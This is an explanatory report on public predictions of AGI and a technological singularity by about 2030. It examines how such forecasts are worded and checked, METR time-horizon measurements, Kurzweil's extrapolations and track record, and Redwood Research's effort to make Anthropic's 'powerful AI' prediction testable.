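# Public predictions about generative AI and a technological singularity by 2030

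## What do these predictions claim, and who makes them?

Generative AI systems learn from large amounts of data and produce text, code, images, video or actions on request. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, brought them to a mass public. Since then, many people have publicly predicted what generative AI will do and by when. Some predict that it will write most of the world's software, make scientific discoveries or replace most office workers, while others predict that its progress will stall. Some expect a technological singularity by about 2030, meaning a point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. In this report, "commentator" means anyone who makes such predictions, including company heads and newsletter writers.

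### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Many of the dates in circulation are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, so "AGI by 2028" means different things depending on who says it. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes AGI as a system with human-level reasoning in any discipline. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry, sets a much stricter standard. He and the researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that a system should do at least as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Probably nobody alive could pass all ten, so a system could meet the looser definition years before it met Marcus's.

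Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Many commentators expect it to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each round of improvement makes the next one faster or larger. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort yields better models. Any of these steps may be weak. For example, AI research depends on experiments that need chips, so even a vast number of artificial researchers could spend much of their time waiting for computing power. Davidson therefore separates the belief that AI will soon do all the work of AI research from the belief that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. Evidence published in November 2026 moved him strongly towards expecting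 early automation, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion.

Besides improving its own software, AI could create a feedback loop by improving chip technology or by taking over chip production. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* puts the software loop earliest, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. Two people may both predict an intelligence explosion, but the one who thinks it requires factories should expect it to be later and slower than the one who thinks better software is enough.

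### Three senses of "singularity"

Commentators use "singularity" in at least three senses. One is the runaway loop just described, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used the word for a point beyond which prediction fails, because nobody can say what minds cleverer than ours would do. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses it for a merger of people with machines, which he dates to 2045.

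The ideas that share the name "singularity" are not fully compatible. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into schools and placed Kurzweil with those who hold that technology accelerates along smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. A modest version of that view is compatible with Good's and Vinge's, but a strong version contradicts them. If the curves stay smooth and predictable to the end of the century, there is no point beyond which the future becomes unpredictable. And if machines take over invention and work at their own speed, the old curves no longer apply. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that he thinks some of the confusion is deliberate, and that the industry exploits the older dream of uploading human minds.

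Suppose a commentator had said in 2023 that the singularity would begin by the end of 2026. Whether that prediction came true depends on what the commentator meant by "singularity". If it meant that AI would be speeding up its own improvement, a November 2026 report by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, supports the prediction. The report covered research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR found that development there was already running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of the models themselves. If the commentator meant that people would have merged with machines, the prediction is plainly false. If the claim was that forecasting would have become impossible, it is hard to reconcile with the number of people still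 extending trend lines.

Even the favourable reading rests on evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A doubling of speed is also far from runaway acceleration. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun. The word "singularity" can refer to any of these claims, so a speaker can switch between them without saying so.

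### Who is speaking, and what they stand to gain

Company heads see unreleased models and internal data, but they also have something to sell, and predicting that AGI is near helps them raise money and recruit staff. Crowcroft says that Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic talk nonsense to sustain the hype. That is too simple as a general rule, because the companies also publish figures that weaken the grand claims. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) still fail at more than half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An alarming forecast can also hurt a company by inviting regulation.

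Academic critics have no model to sell, but they do have research programmes and past judgements to defend. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent gain in coding to conventional software tools attached to the models. He counts this as another vindication of "neurosymbolic" AI, the hybrid approach he favours. He may well be right about the tools, but he also has a stake in that explanation.

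Futurists such as Kurzweil make their living from books and lectures, and the dates they predict are usually so far ahead that they face no consequences for an error for decades. Scenario writers predict nearer events. The best known are the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* gives a dated account of how AI might surpass its makers. Scenario writers want to warn people, and alarming warnings attract more readers. But a dated scenario also gives critics many details to check, and if people heed the warning, they may prevent the events it predicts.

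Many of the most alarmed people belong to a small circle. Mother Jones notes that Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, are married. Agreement among people this close is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. METR can look inside Anthropic only on terms that Anthropic sets, and critics have asked whether it can act as a check on the company under those conditions.

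Forecasters, in the narrower sense, answer questions with fixed terms on platforms such as Metaculus or in tournaments, and they build up a track record. They have the clearest reason to be accurate, at least on questions that close soon, since nobody will be rewarded for a correct forecast about 2050 for a long time. Online personalities need readers and sometimes sponsors. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania argues that popular charts of AI progress can mislead. The post carries an advertisement from Mechanize, a firm recruiting engineers to build "the most exciting technology of our time". Its argument is more cautious than its sponsor's message, so readers can't always tell which way a forecast leans from who sponsors it.

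### Four ways to state a forecast

A point-date prediction names a specific year. Kokotajlo wrote in the autumn of 2026 that it seemed "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Without the hedge "seemed", this claim would be false if 2027 ended without an intelligence explosion.

A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, so half of the probability lies later, sometimes much later. A person whose median for AGI is 2035 can consistently give it a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving after 2060. The spread may also be very wide. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the main contributors to METR's work on time horizons points out that changing a single poorly known setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The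 setting governs how much harder or easier each further doubling of AI capability becomes.

Predictions are most useful when they give a numerical probability and a deadline. Christiano, speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. One reader will take "reasonable chance" to mean 5% and another 40%. If six months passed without either event, that would count much more against the 40% estimate than the 5% one.

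Statements about what "could" or "may" happen assert only a possibility, and no outcome by a given date can refute them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that on a naive extrapolation full recursive self-improvement (AI developing its own successors) may be less than a year away. He also lists what could prevent it, including unforeseen bottlenecks and a decision by the companies to stop. Cotra similarly remarks that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Both describe what would happen if a trend continued unchanged, but newspapers tend to print such remarks as forecasts.

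### What a benchmark measures

Commentators on every side appeal to benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a demanding benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. It covers eleven fields, from chip design to law, and the best model scored 12%. Results depend on which tasks are included, and Kan and colleagues deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the early revenue from AI to come from elsewhere. Rankings also vary by field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, but Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* finds Fable ahead by 167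 to 164 on software engineering alone.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to convert a model's benchmark results into a length of human working time, called a time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human working time, p is the model's chance of success, and b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h / 4^(1/b).

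In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The uncertainty range was 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours with its tasks. At 80% success, the model's horizon was about 4 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. They reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

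These figures describe how hard a task is, not how long a model can work unattended. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

### Why a high score need not mean a useful worker

Marcus's main complaint about the 16-hour figure is that succeeding half the time is a low standard. METR's author agrees that some work is not worth automating below 98% reliability. On tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so an employer would need to know in advance which group a given job belonged to.

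The tasks are tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses limits that METR itself had listed: a computer can score every task automatically, no other agents take part, and few tasks punish a mistake. Timothy B. Lee observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that in an ordinary workplace, goals change during the work and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire, not an experienced employee, could do in two hours. Horizons can also be much shorter outside software. In one METR follow-up, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable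 Tasks* (2026).

Records of real use are now available alongside benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes, based on the same OpenAI report, that work that looks complete can still contain errors that take a person substantial effort to correct.

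Both of OpenAI's success rates by task length are below 50%, so its 50% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, must be somewhat shorter. Extrapolating from those two figures gives a horizon of roughly two hours, compared with the 16 or more that METR measured for a model from the spring. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ. The gap widens at higher reliability, because success in OpenAI's data changes slowly with task length and only much shorter tasks would reach 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after some adjustments of his own, and nine minutes for Google.

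OpenAI's agents are nevertheless improving, and their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam grants that steady exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings, but he disagrees with the forecasters about how fast the doublings come in real work. Seven doublings would take a little over two years at one every four months, ending in early 2029, while a rate of one a year would push the end to late 2033.

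## Where did the expectation of a singularity by about 2030 come from?

The expectation is older than generative AI. In 1993, Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030, and since 1999 Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029. Kurzweil dates the singularity itself to 2045, but people easily confuse the two years. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu cites an article about Kurzweil headlined "A Google Exec Just Claimed The Singularity Will Happen by 2029". Vinge and Kurzweil both reasoned mainly from improvements in computer hardware, and both adopted a 1965 argument that includes no date.

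### Good's argument and the first dated forecasts

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave the argument its standard form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so one such machine would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

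The argument leaves open how fast this would happen. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years. If each later one instead takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements run out first, only five fit into a century.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) also quotes Good's view that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast made at just above even odds.

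Other pioneers were bolder. In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had recently written a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. Neither Simon nor Minsky based his dates on a measured trend.

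In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in hardware to find when computers would match it. He predicted that a supercomputer would do so by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Vernor Vinge reports that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with Moravec that parity between computers and brains was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032.

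### Vinge's window

Vinge's essay gives two deadlines. In the abstract, he claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by March 2023. He later credited the writer Charles Platt with pointing out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid the same vagueness, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

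The first deadline passed about four months after the release of ChatGPT, and no machine then surpassed people in general. But Vinge allowed other routes. Large computer networks might "wake up", biologists might improve the human brain, or people might work so closely with computers that the pair would count as superhumanly intelligent. Read generously, this last description could fit a scientist with a chatbot. However, Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that is enough, the prediction had nearly come true when he made it, so it tells us little about 2030.

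Vinge says his belief rests largely on the steady progress of hardware, which explains why his window nearly coincides with the workshop's range for hardware parity. He also expected software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would come only after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. If parity came late in the workshop's range, in 2032, and software took longer still, his own premises would put the event after his window closed.

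He took the possibility of failure seriously. A minority at the workshop thought that single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, which would make the computers of 1992 as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If they were right, he wrote, there might never be a singularity, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. Performance did not level off then. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, extended his graph of computing power per dollar to 2008 and found it still rising. This growth removes one reason to doubt that a singularity will happen, but it does not show that anyone will develop the software needed for one.

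Vinge also added a claim about speed, which Good's argument lacks. He wrote that there "seems no reason" why progress would not create still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale. His analogy was that people solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads, and faster minds would widen the gap again. The analogy makes a speed-up plausible, but it doesn't show how much harder each successive improvement would be.

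### Kurzweil's extrapolation, step by step

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001), an inventor who worked on speech recognition, argues that each stage of an evolutionary process, whether in life or technology, provides the tools for the next, so the process speeds up. In his account, any one technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off. But as it approaches its limit, people look for a replacement, and the overall trend continues. He counts Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as the fifth such technology in computing. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

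Kurzweil also claims that the speed of overall technical progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Overall progress has no unit of measurement, so it's hard to know what would confirm or refute this claim. His dates, however, depend on computing, which can be measured.

The second step concerns the price of computation. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001, so the growth rate was itself increasing.

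His mathematical appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), models why. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help people design better computers. Together these give dW/dt = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If total spending on computers also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = ce^(kt)W, and its solution is a double exponential, an exponential curve whose exponent also grows exponentially. However, doubling computing power may not double the rate of learning, since engineers also need factories, experiments and time.

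Neither version has a mathematical singularity, where W becomes infinite at a definite date. For that, the growth rate would have to rise more steeply with W, for example as dW/dt = W². Kurzweil considers this equation but sets it aside because matter and energy are finite and the data fit a double exponential. His curve therefore has no break at 2045.

The formula he fits to the data, with S for calculations per second per $1,000, is

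S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

For 1900 it gives 10^−5, or one calculation in about 28 hours. For 2000 it gives 2.5 billion calculations per second.

The third step is to estimate how much computation the brain does. In 2001, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10^19 for one that reproduces the behaviour of every neuron and connection. The formula gives 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2023, the year Kurzweil names. By 2029 it gives 1.2 × 10^18, so $1,000 would buy the equivalent of about 120 brains at 10^16 per brain.

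Even a large error in the brain estimate would not change the date of parity much. Using the detailed figure of 10^19, which is a thousand times higher, moves parity only from 2023 to the middle of 2031. Another factor of a thousand moves it to 2039. Kurzweil makes this point too, and it holds as long as growth follows the curve.

Computers fell behind Kurzweil's curve, though it is hard to say by how much. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he expected an ordinary personal computer to perform about 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2019. A blog post, *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and performed 11 trillion per second, about 1,800 times fewer. The comparison is harsh, because a desktop computer is an expensive way to buy computing power. Kurzweil also assumes, for dates from 2000 onwards, a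 type of neural-network calculation at least a hundred times cheaper than the conventional type. Adjusting for a factor of a hundred still leaves the iMac about 18 times short, a delay of roughly four years on his curve.

The conclusion depends on the last step, from hardware to intelligence. Kurzweil calls sufficient hardware necessary but not sufficient. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he accepts that the software is the more controversial part. His preferred source for it is the brain, whose design he expects engineers to copy from increasingly detailed scans. But a detailed scan does not explain how a brain thinks, and Kurzweil has no curve showing progress toward that explanation. The timing is also awkward, because he expected the most practical scanners, robots the size of blood cells, to become viable by 2030, about when the AI they were meant to help build should already exist.

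The formula therefore yields 2023 for hardware, and Kurzweil's judgement adds six years for software to reach 2029. If the software took thirty years, the same formula and brain estimate would lead to 2053. His earlier dates support this reading. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil expected a brain-speed personal computer in 2012. According to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, in 1990 he expected machines able to pass for human in conversation around 2020, and by 2005 he had moved that date to 2029. The hardware date slipped by eleven years and the intelligence date by about nine, while the allowance for software stayed at six to eight years.

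Even so, the least supported step in Kurzweil's argument may turn out to be right by luck. In 2001, he suggested several routes to human-level AI. In one, large neural networks would learn to understand language, computers would read for themselves by the second decade of the century, and people could then have them read all the world's literature. This roughly describes how companies now train language models. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, it will probably come more from this route than from the brain scans he thought most compelling.

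The date 2045 comes from further along the same curve. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's claim that by then we will multiply our effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. His formula gives 2.4 × 10^24 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2045. At a trillion dollars a year, his 2005 figure for world spending on computation, that buys about 24 million times the computing power of all human brains combined. The multiple reaches a billion in about 2049, or sooner if spending grows. The year 2045 is a round date on a rising curve of computing power, which Kurzweil again treats as a measure of intelligence.

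### How his dated predictions fared

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also made forecasts for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil graded his own forecasts for 2009. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers to grade forecasts for the same year on a five-point scale from true to false, and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He repeated the exercise for 2019 with a larger group, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the share of forecasts that received each grade.

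| Forecasts for | Who judged | Predictions | True | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 78% correct, 8% "essentially correct" | 2% (and 12% partly correct) |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 12% true, 12% weakly true | 52% false, 15% weakly false |

A separate group of volunteers, on a site called Youtopia, judged the predictions for 2009 more harshly, rating 30% true and 57% false. The remaining judgements in each volunteer assessment were undecided.

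Kurzweil's figure of 86% counts both the predictions he rates correct and those he rates "essentially correct". The second group are predictions he expected to come true within a year or two, and he thinks it fair to count them because the book gave its forecasts by decade. One was a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second, which he forecast for 2009 and which IBM was due to start running in 2012. Counting this group explains little of the disagreement between Kurzweil and Armstrong's volunteers. Without it he still scores 78%, and the volunteers' verdicts would give him only 54% even if every undecided one went in his favour.

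Most of the gap comes from how the judges read the predictions. Kurzweil forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct partly because people carry phones in their pockets and clip music players to their shirts. He also forecast that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on the desk and noted that some devices have several processors. A reader who takes "embedded" and "computer" in their ordinary senses would mark both predictions false. The volunteers may also have made mistakes in the other direction. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that they did not always know how widely a new technology had spread, while Kurzweil tended to overestimate it.

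The totals also differ because assessors disagree on what counts as one prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the book, not 147, and counted 102 of them as right or essentially right. Armstrong found 172. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave the forecast half credit even though its only interesting part was wrong.

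Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He thought even 30% was much better than chance, but told readers who asked that this was a subjective impression, because predictions this varied have no obvious base rate. Without a comparable list of predictions from 1999, it's hard to tell whether 42% is good. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, still had the 86% figure in the title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* in 2026.

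The 2019 results are more relevant to Kurzweil's 2029 forecasts because they test predictions made twenty years ahead instead of ten, and they are much worse. His virtual reality predictions particularly hurt his record. He expected phone calls with three-dimensional images that could pass for a person in the room, and fully convincing artificial touch. Another commenter on Armstrong's earlier post thought the 2019 list showed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software such as speech recognition and translation. If that is right, the record casts more doubt on the part of his method with the most data behind it than on the part with the least.

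Armstrong proposed checking Kurzweil's list of predictions for 2019 again in 2029 and 2039. If most of them have come true by 2029, Kurzweil was ten years early. If that takes until 2039, he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. The first error would move his 1999 forecast of human-level AI from 2029 to 2039, and the second would move it to 2059.

### The bet on a Turing test by 2029

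One of Kurzweil's forecasts, that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, is the subject of a $20,000 bet with written rules (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). In the test, judges exchange text messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that no computer would pass by then. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

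*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out much stricter rules than those of most public demonstrations. Three judges each spend two hours with each of four candidates, one computer and three people, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. This second requirement is surprisingly hard to meet because the computer has to finish among the two most human candidates out of four. A computer that nobody could tell from a person would do so only about half the time, or somewhat more often with ties.

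A session has at least three such trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral, settles the details. Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money for it. When a chatbot named Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he found it lacking and expected many dubious claims before a real pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

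The bet is still open. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters about it in *By 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*, and in late October 2025 they collectively put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%.

In a film Kurzweil made, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033, so Kapor wins the money. Kurzweil argues that his vision would still be essentially correct, because his critics expected the wait to last centuries. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls a conference at Stanford in 2000 where about 80% of several hundred AI experts agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take a hundred years. If his recollection is accurate, an error of four years would be small next to theirs, though his prediction for 2029 would still have failed.

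### Has Kurzweil changed his dates?

Kurzweil has kept his dates in recent interviews. He will be 81 in 2029, and critics often accuse forecasters of choosing dates within their own lifetimes. In 2024 he told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that AI would pass the Turing test by 2029, probably sooner, and that he was "sticking with" 2045 for the singularity. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes a more recent conversation on Diamandis's podcast, where Kurzweil said "I still predict 2029" for AGI and rejected Elon Musk's date of 2026 as too early to convince people. Diamandis was still using 2029 when he advertised an event with Kurzweil for May 2026.

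The definitions behind the forecasts have changed more than the dates. For years, Kurzweil's test of human-level AI was the Turing test. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* summarises an interview in which he says that a machine that passes it only matches an ordinary person, and that AGI requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine them. By this harder standard, he could win his bet with Kapor in 2029 and still be wrong in his forecast of AGI for the same year.

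Kurzweil's description of the singularity has become easier to satisfy. In 2001 he described it as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures the fabric of human history. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, he called it the point where computers change our view of what is important and change who we are, which some people would say has already happened. He also used to predict a billionfold increase in intelligence by 2045, but in the Lifeboat Foundation's summary, merging with AI by that year makes people only a thousand times more intelligent.

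## How is a public statement turned into a claim that can be checked?

Kurzweil and Armstrong's volunteers disagreed mainly because nobody had settled beforehand what his sentences meant. A checker can avoid much of this trouble by working through six steps:

1. Find the speaker's own words and their date, since summaries often drop a condition or a hedge.
2. Read the verb as a range of probability. "Will" claims more than "probably", which claims more than "could".
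3. Define the event so that an optimist and a sceptic would agree on whether it had happened.
4. Fix the deadline, including the meaning of phrases such as "early 2027".
5. Name the evidence that will count, and who will judge it, before looking at the outcome.
6. Give a verdict of true, false, partly true or not checkable. A prediction stays open until its deadline passes or the event happens.

"Partly true" suits a prediction with several parts, some of which came true, but it shouldn't be used as a milder label for a prediction that was simply wrong. "Not checkable" suits a statement that no evidence could refute, such as one that says only that something "could" happen, or a statement whose key term has no agreed meaning.

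Mistakes at the first step are common. Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collects and grades AI predictions every year. In her list for 2025, she at first wrote that the research group Forethought predicted a century of progress by 2035. She replaced the entry after a reader pointed out that Forethought meant ten years from the arrival of transformative AI, whenever that comes. Another entry quotes a prediction that a line of research "will" yield a small model as good as GPT-4 within six months, but omits the probability of about 75% given in the original post. Readers also disagreed about what to count when checking a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write 90% of code. People still argue over how to score Gary Marcus's predictions for 2024.

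### What Anthropic said about "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic predicted the arrival of what it calls "powerful AI". The company worded the prediction differently in different places.

| Where | Wording | Latest date it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | none |
| Formal submission to the White House, 6 March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | none, strictly |
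| The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
| Summary on Anthropic's website, March 2025 | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | early 2027 |

The website summary, which jessicata's list quotes, makes the strongest claim about timing. In it, Anthropic attributes the date to Amodei's essay, but the essay makes a weaker claim. Anthropic's (2025) formal submission to the government on AI policy is also weaker on the date, but it adds an unqualified "will" about the presidential term.

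*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 blog post by a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research, tries to turn these statements into one testable claim. The author reads "we expect" as a probability above 50%, "could" as perhaps more than 25%, and "will be built during this Administration" as perhaps 80% by January 2029. For the early 2027 date, the author settles on about 50%. As with Christiano's "reasonable chance", the probability chosen determines how much a failed prediction should count against the person or company that made it.

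The submission and the summary give powerful AI the same four properties:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- It can use every interface available to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
- It can reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and ask for clarification as a capable employee would.
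- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

### How Redwood made the prediction testable

The four properties don't specify what work such a system could take over, so Redwood used the fuller description in Amodei's essay. There, powerful AI runs as millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Redwood inferred that it could do virtually all AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people do it now. In most scientific fields, it could also do nearly all the remote research work of any single company. It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though a shortage of chips might prevent it from doing them all at once.

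The author took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year but charitably allowed the first half. If AI systems obviously aren't capable of "any of these" things at the start of July 2027, the prediction is clearly false. This rule is ambiguous, because it could require all three abilities to be missing or only one. The author partly fixed this by making the automation of AI research the minimum. Employees of AI companies should find that fairly easy to judge, but outsiders would find it harder because a system that a company kept secret would also count.

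Redwood's test may be stricter than what Anthropic told the government, since none of the four properties mentions millions of copies or superhuman speed. One commenter on jessicata's list thought the Nobel clause covers only tasks that a prizewinner could do in hours, days or maybe weeks, because Nobel-winning discoveries take years. A system could meet that standard and still be unable to run AI research by itself. In defence, the author notes that Anthropic also describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which suggests much more than one very able assistant.

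### Why Redwood's author gave it about 6%

The low estimate was based mainly on METR's time horizons. In late 2025, the trend pointed to a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks, so the author halved METR's figures to estimate horizons for that work.

Redwood then asked what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic were right. It used the schedule of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which comparable AI arrives in September 2027. Anthropic's date was six months earlier, and real progress was about four months behind the scenario, so the scenario's remaining 27 months of progress had to fit into about 17 months, or about 60% of the original time.

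| Date | What a path to powerful AI by March 2027 would require |
| --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes one-day engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
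| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
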